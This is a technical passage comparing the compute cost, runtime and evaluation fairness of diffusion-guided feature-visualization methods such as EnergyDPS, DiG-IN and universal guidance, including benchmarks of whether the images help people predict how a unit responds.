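The 240 classifier gradients come from 15 rounds of 16 crops each, for one classifier. Adding forward and backward passes together is reasonable because they take roughly the same amount of arithmetic. Most layers multiply by their weights once in the forward pass and by the transposed weights once in the backward pass. Training needs a third multiplication to compute the gradient for the weights, but that isn't needed here because the weights stay fixed.

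DiG-IN runs a whole sampler for every update, but it needs only 15% more denoiser passes than one guided run of 1,000 steps. This comparison depends heavily on $T$. The V4 experiments guided the sampler for 100 steps or fewer, which takes at most 200 passes. Universal guidance with 100 steps and $k=10$ needs 2,000 passes, the same as plug-in guidance with 1,000 steps. It would be useful to know which of these two gives better images.

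DiG-IN's total also excludes the starting-prompt search it runs for neuron targets. This search generates eight pictures for each of five candidate objects, with 25 steps per picture. That takes 2,000 denoiser calls, more than all the forward calls in the optimization. The search also requires the neuron's activations on the whole training set.

### Measured time and memory

Zhou and colleagues measured four methods on one H100, a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory. One MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.

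| Method | Seconds per sample | Peak memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 48 | 7,765 |
| EnergyDPS | 96 | 14,567 |
| DiffExplainer | 217 | 26,471 |
| Dataset search | 4,252 | 3,865 |

The table has no row for universal guidance, optimization of the starting noise or score distillation. DiffExplainer is the closest to latent optimization, because it backpropagates through a diffusion model to a prompt encoding. But it uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, while EnergyDPS uses an unconditional ImageNet model, so DiffExplainer may take longer and use more memory because its model is larger rather than because of the coupling.

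The measurements allow rough estimates for the missing methods on the ImageNet model. MACO and EnergyDPS both take 1,000 steps. If they spend the same time per step on DINOv3, the denoiser accounts for 48 of EnergyDPS's 96 seconds. If something else slows MACO's steps, such as averaging over several crops, the denoiser could account for nearly all 96 seconds. Depending on the denoiser's share, 1,000 updates of score distillation would take about 50 to 70 seconds, and 15 rounds of latent optimization with 25 steps would take about 40 to 55. Universal guidance with 1,000 steps and $k=10$ would take 16 minutes.

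The figure for latent optimization is probably too low. DiG-IN can use just 15 rounds because it mainly changes the prompt encodings. An unconditional model has no prompt encodings, and searching over the noise alone would probably take more rounds.

Singh and colleagues directly compared two couplings on Stable Diffusion 1.5, running 500 steps on an A100, an older GPU. An image took 14 seconds without guidance, 82 with DPS and 1,241 with universal guidance.

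If only denoiser passes took time, DPS would take 28 seconds, twice the unguided time. The other 54 seconds must come largely from the decoder and the guiding network, which also run forward and backward at every step. The number of classifier gradients can therefore matter more than the number of denoiser passes in a latent diffusion model. This favours latent optimization, which decodes one image per round.

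Runtimes from different papers are hard to compare. Görgün and colleagues report 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, about half of what Zhou and colleagues measured, but the two groups used different networks and settings.

### Why dataset search gets cheaper with every unit

Dataset search can cover many features in one scan of ImageNet, because the network computes all its features whenever it processes an image. The scan keeps a running list of the best photographs for each feature, so the time per feature falls almost in proportion to the number of features. Zhou and colleagues count a full scan for a single feature, which makes dataset search look like the slowest method by far.

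EnergyDPS takes 384 seconds per feature to produce a visualization of four images, so the scan takes less time in total for twelve or more features. Zhou and colleagues' transcoder has nearly 10,000 features or more, judging by the feature numbers they give. For 10,000 features, the scan would take less than half a second per feature, while EnergyDPS would occupy the H100 for 44 days.

The scan is often necessary anyway. Zhou and colleagues use the four best photographs to set the target activation for every method, and DiG-IN uses the best five to choose its starting prompt. So the realistic choice is whether to add synthesized images to photographs already available. Synthesis is worth the extra computation only if it shows something the photographs don't, such as which of several objects in them matters.

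### Holding the prior, the unit and the activation fixed

We can attribute a difference between two sets of pictures to the coupling only if both sets were made with the same diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues used an unconditional model for EnergyDPS and Stable Diffusion, a conditional one, for the comparison. They argue that this makes the comparison conservative, because unconditional models often fit their data worse than conditional ones. But their transcoder, their reference photographs and EnergyDPS's diffusion model all come from ImageNet, and Stable Diffusion's training images don't, which could favour EnergyDPS.

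An unconditional ImageNet model would suit a comparison of all four couplings, because it can also run deterministically and compute denoising errors. The comparison would have to leave out only DiG-IN's prompt encodings.

The methods also have to visualize the same unit, with the same pooling, and reach the same value of the original objective. Otherwise, a method may appear better only because its guidance was stronger. This may be true of universal guidance in Singh and colleagues' results. Averaged over tasks that imitate a reference picture's style, face or brush strokes, universal guidance raised similarity to the reference by 86% over the unguided model, and DPS raised it by 12%. But universal guidance also raised the FID to 2.9 times the unguided value, compared with 1.1 times for DPS, and matched the text prompts less well.

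Their test with a network that rates attractiveness is easier to interpret because some of the scores happen to be close. The last row shows their own method, which uses no gradients. It runs several copies of the image for a block of steps and keeps the copy whose predicted clean image scores best.

| Method | Objective, relative to unguided | FID, relative to unguided |
|---|---|---|
| Universal guidance | 1.30 | 7.53 |
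| FreeDoM | 1.29 | 4.07 |
| Manifold preserving guidance | 1.22 | 6.55 |
| Blockwise selection | 1.27 | 2.59 |

At nearly the same objective value, universal guidance moved the images much further from the reference distribution than FreeDoM did. Manifold preserving guidance did worse than FreeDoM on both measures, so those two can be compared without matching their objective values. These results are for an attractiveness score. The methods could rank differently on a sparse feature that rarely activates, especially if one of them doesn't use gradients.

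Matching requires extra runs that the published times don't include. Testing five strengths with one image each would add 480 seconds per feature to EnergyDPS, which is more than the four final images take.

Each method should also get a similar amount of tuning, since a method with several settings can win just because the search tries more combinations. In a comparison of image-restoration methods, *Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling* tried four DPS step sizes from 0.3 to 1.0 at the higher noise levels. For manifold preserving guidance, it searched from 0.25 to 40. On face images, the best DPS setting at those noise levels was always 1.0, the largest it tried, so a larger value might have been better. Lee and Lee chose DPS for their experiments partly because it has only one strength to set.

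### Seeds and failed runs

Several seeds are necessary because a single good picture may be luck. When comparing methods, testing many units with a few seeds each is probably more useful than testing a few units with many seeds. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a pilot study comparing vision models, in which the number of features tested mattered more for a stable result than the number of trials per feature.

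A fair comparison counts failed runs in both the quality score and the compute used, but the ratings of DiG-IN's counterfactuals cover only successful runs. If a fraction $f$ of runs succeeds, the expected compute per success is the compute per run divided by $f$.

Comparing settings by compute per success can reverse their ranking. In the TFG benchmark, 40.9% of ImageNet images reached their class with one pass per sampling step, and 59.8% did with four. Four passes take about four times as much compute, so each success takes 6.7 units of compute instead of 2.4. Discarding failures from short runs would take less compute than repeating the steps. But if a researcher uses the second classifier to discard images, it becomes part of the search, and an independent check requires a third classifier.

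### What an unoptimized classifier can reveal

Results from Görgün and colleagues show why the check has to come from a network that the search didn't use. They compared their method, VITAL, with DeepInversion, an older method that optimizes the class logit and also matches feature statistics. Both methods generated images for a ResNet50, which recognized 100% of DeepInversion's images and 99.9% of VITAL's. CLIP, which neither method had used, recognized 29.9% of DeepInversion's images, 66.6% of VITAL's and 69.1% of real photographs.

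Neither method uses a diffusion model, but the same gap could appear between two guided samplers. The check is still biased because VITAL matches its images to real photographs of the class, so CLIP may be recognizing what VITAL copied from the photographs rather than what the ResNet50 learned. A diffusion model given the class name would have the same advantage.

### Do the images help predict the unit?

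For a hidden unit, the remaining check is whether someone who has seen the visualization can predict how the unit responds to new images.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes such a test with 174 participants. They saw visualizations for a class output, then two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered by a square, and chose the copy they thought would excite the output more. Using the same photograph twice prevents participants from relying on its general subject. A control group saw no visualizations, to measure how well people guess unaided. The visualization method significantly affected how often participants chose correctly.

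In an older and more common test, people see images that excite the unit strongly and weakly, then choose which of two new images excites it more. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly exciting images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which should have left people guessing. They still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out what the unit does not respond to. The ResNet had the higher published score, 83% against 80%, but the transformer gained more over these baselines, 26 points against 23.

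Colin and colleagues therefore had people click on the place in a new image where they expected a feature to respond, or describe the feature in their own words. Of the six networks tested, people were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, but it had the lowest score for clicking in the right place and the least agreement between descriptions. This is another reason to be cautious about the clarity ratings for EnergyDPS. The study doesn't compare visualization methods, because participants always saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and heatmaps.

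*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most suitable existing benchmark for comparing couplings. It contains 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, each with five pairs of test images. The network's overall representations of the two images in a pair are similar, but the feature's activation differs strongly between them. An AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, uses an explanation of the feature to predict which image activates it more, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

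They synthesize images by changing the feature inside a photograph's representation and decoding the result, without a diffusion model. The table gives the accuracy for DINOv3 features.

| Explanation shown | Bird photographs (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Most activating photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| The same, with synthesized images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
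| Most and least activating photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All of these images | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Synthesized images helped with birds but reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Photographs that barely activate the feature helped more than synthesized images in both cases. Guided samplers could provide a similar contrast by pairing each guided image with the unguided image generated from the same starting noise.

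The benchmark leaves out features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. It would therefore miss units like those DiG-IN linked to sand and dry grass, for which a synthesized image may be most useful. It also relies on an AI rater, whose answers would need to be checked against human answers.

No published test on this benchmark has included diffusion-guided images. Generating four EnergyDPS images for each of the 1,000 features would take about 107 hours on one H100. Trying five strengths per feature to match the activations would take another 133 hours.
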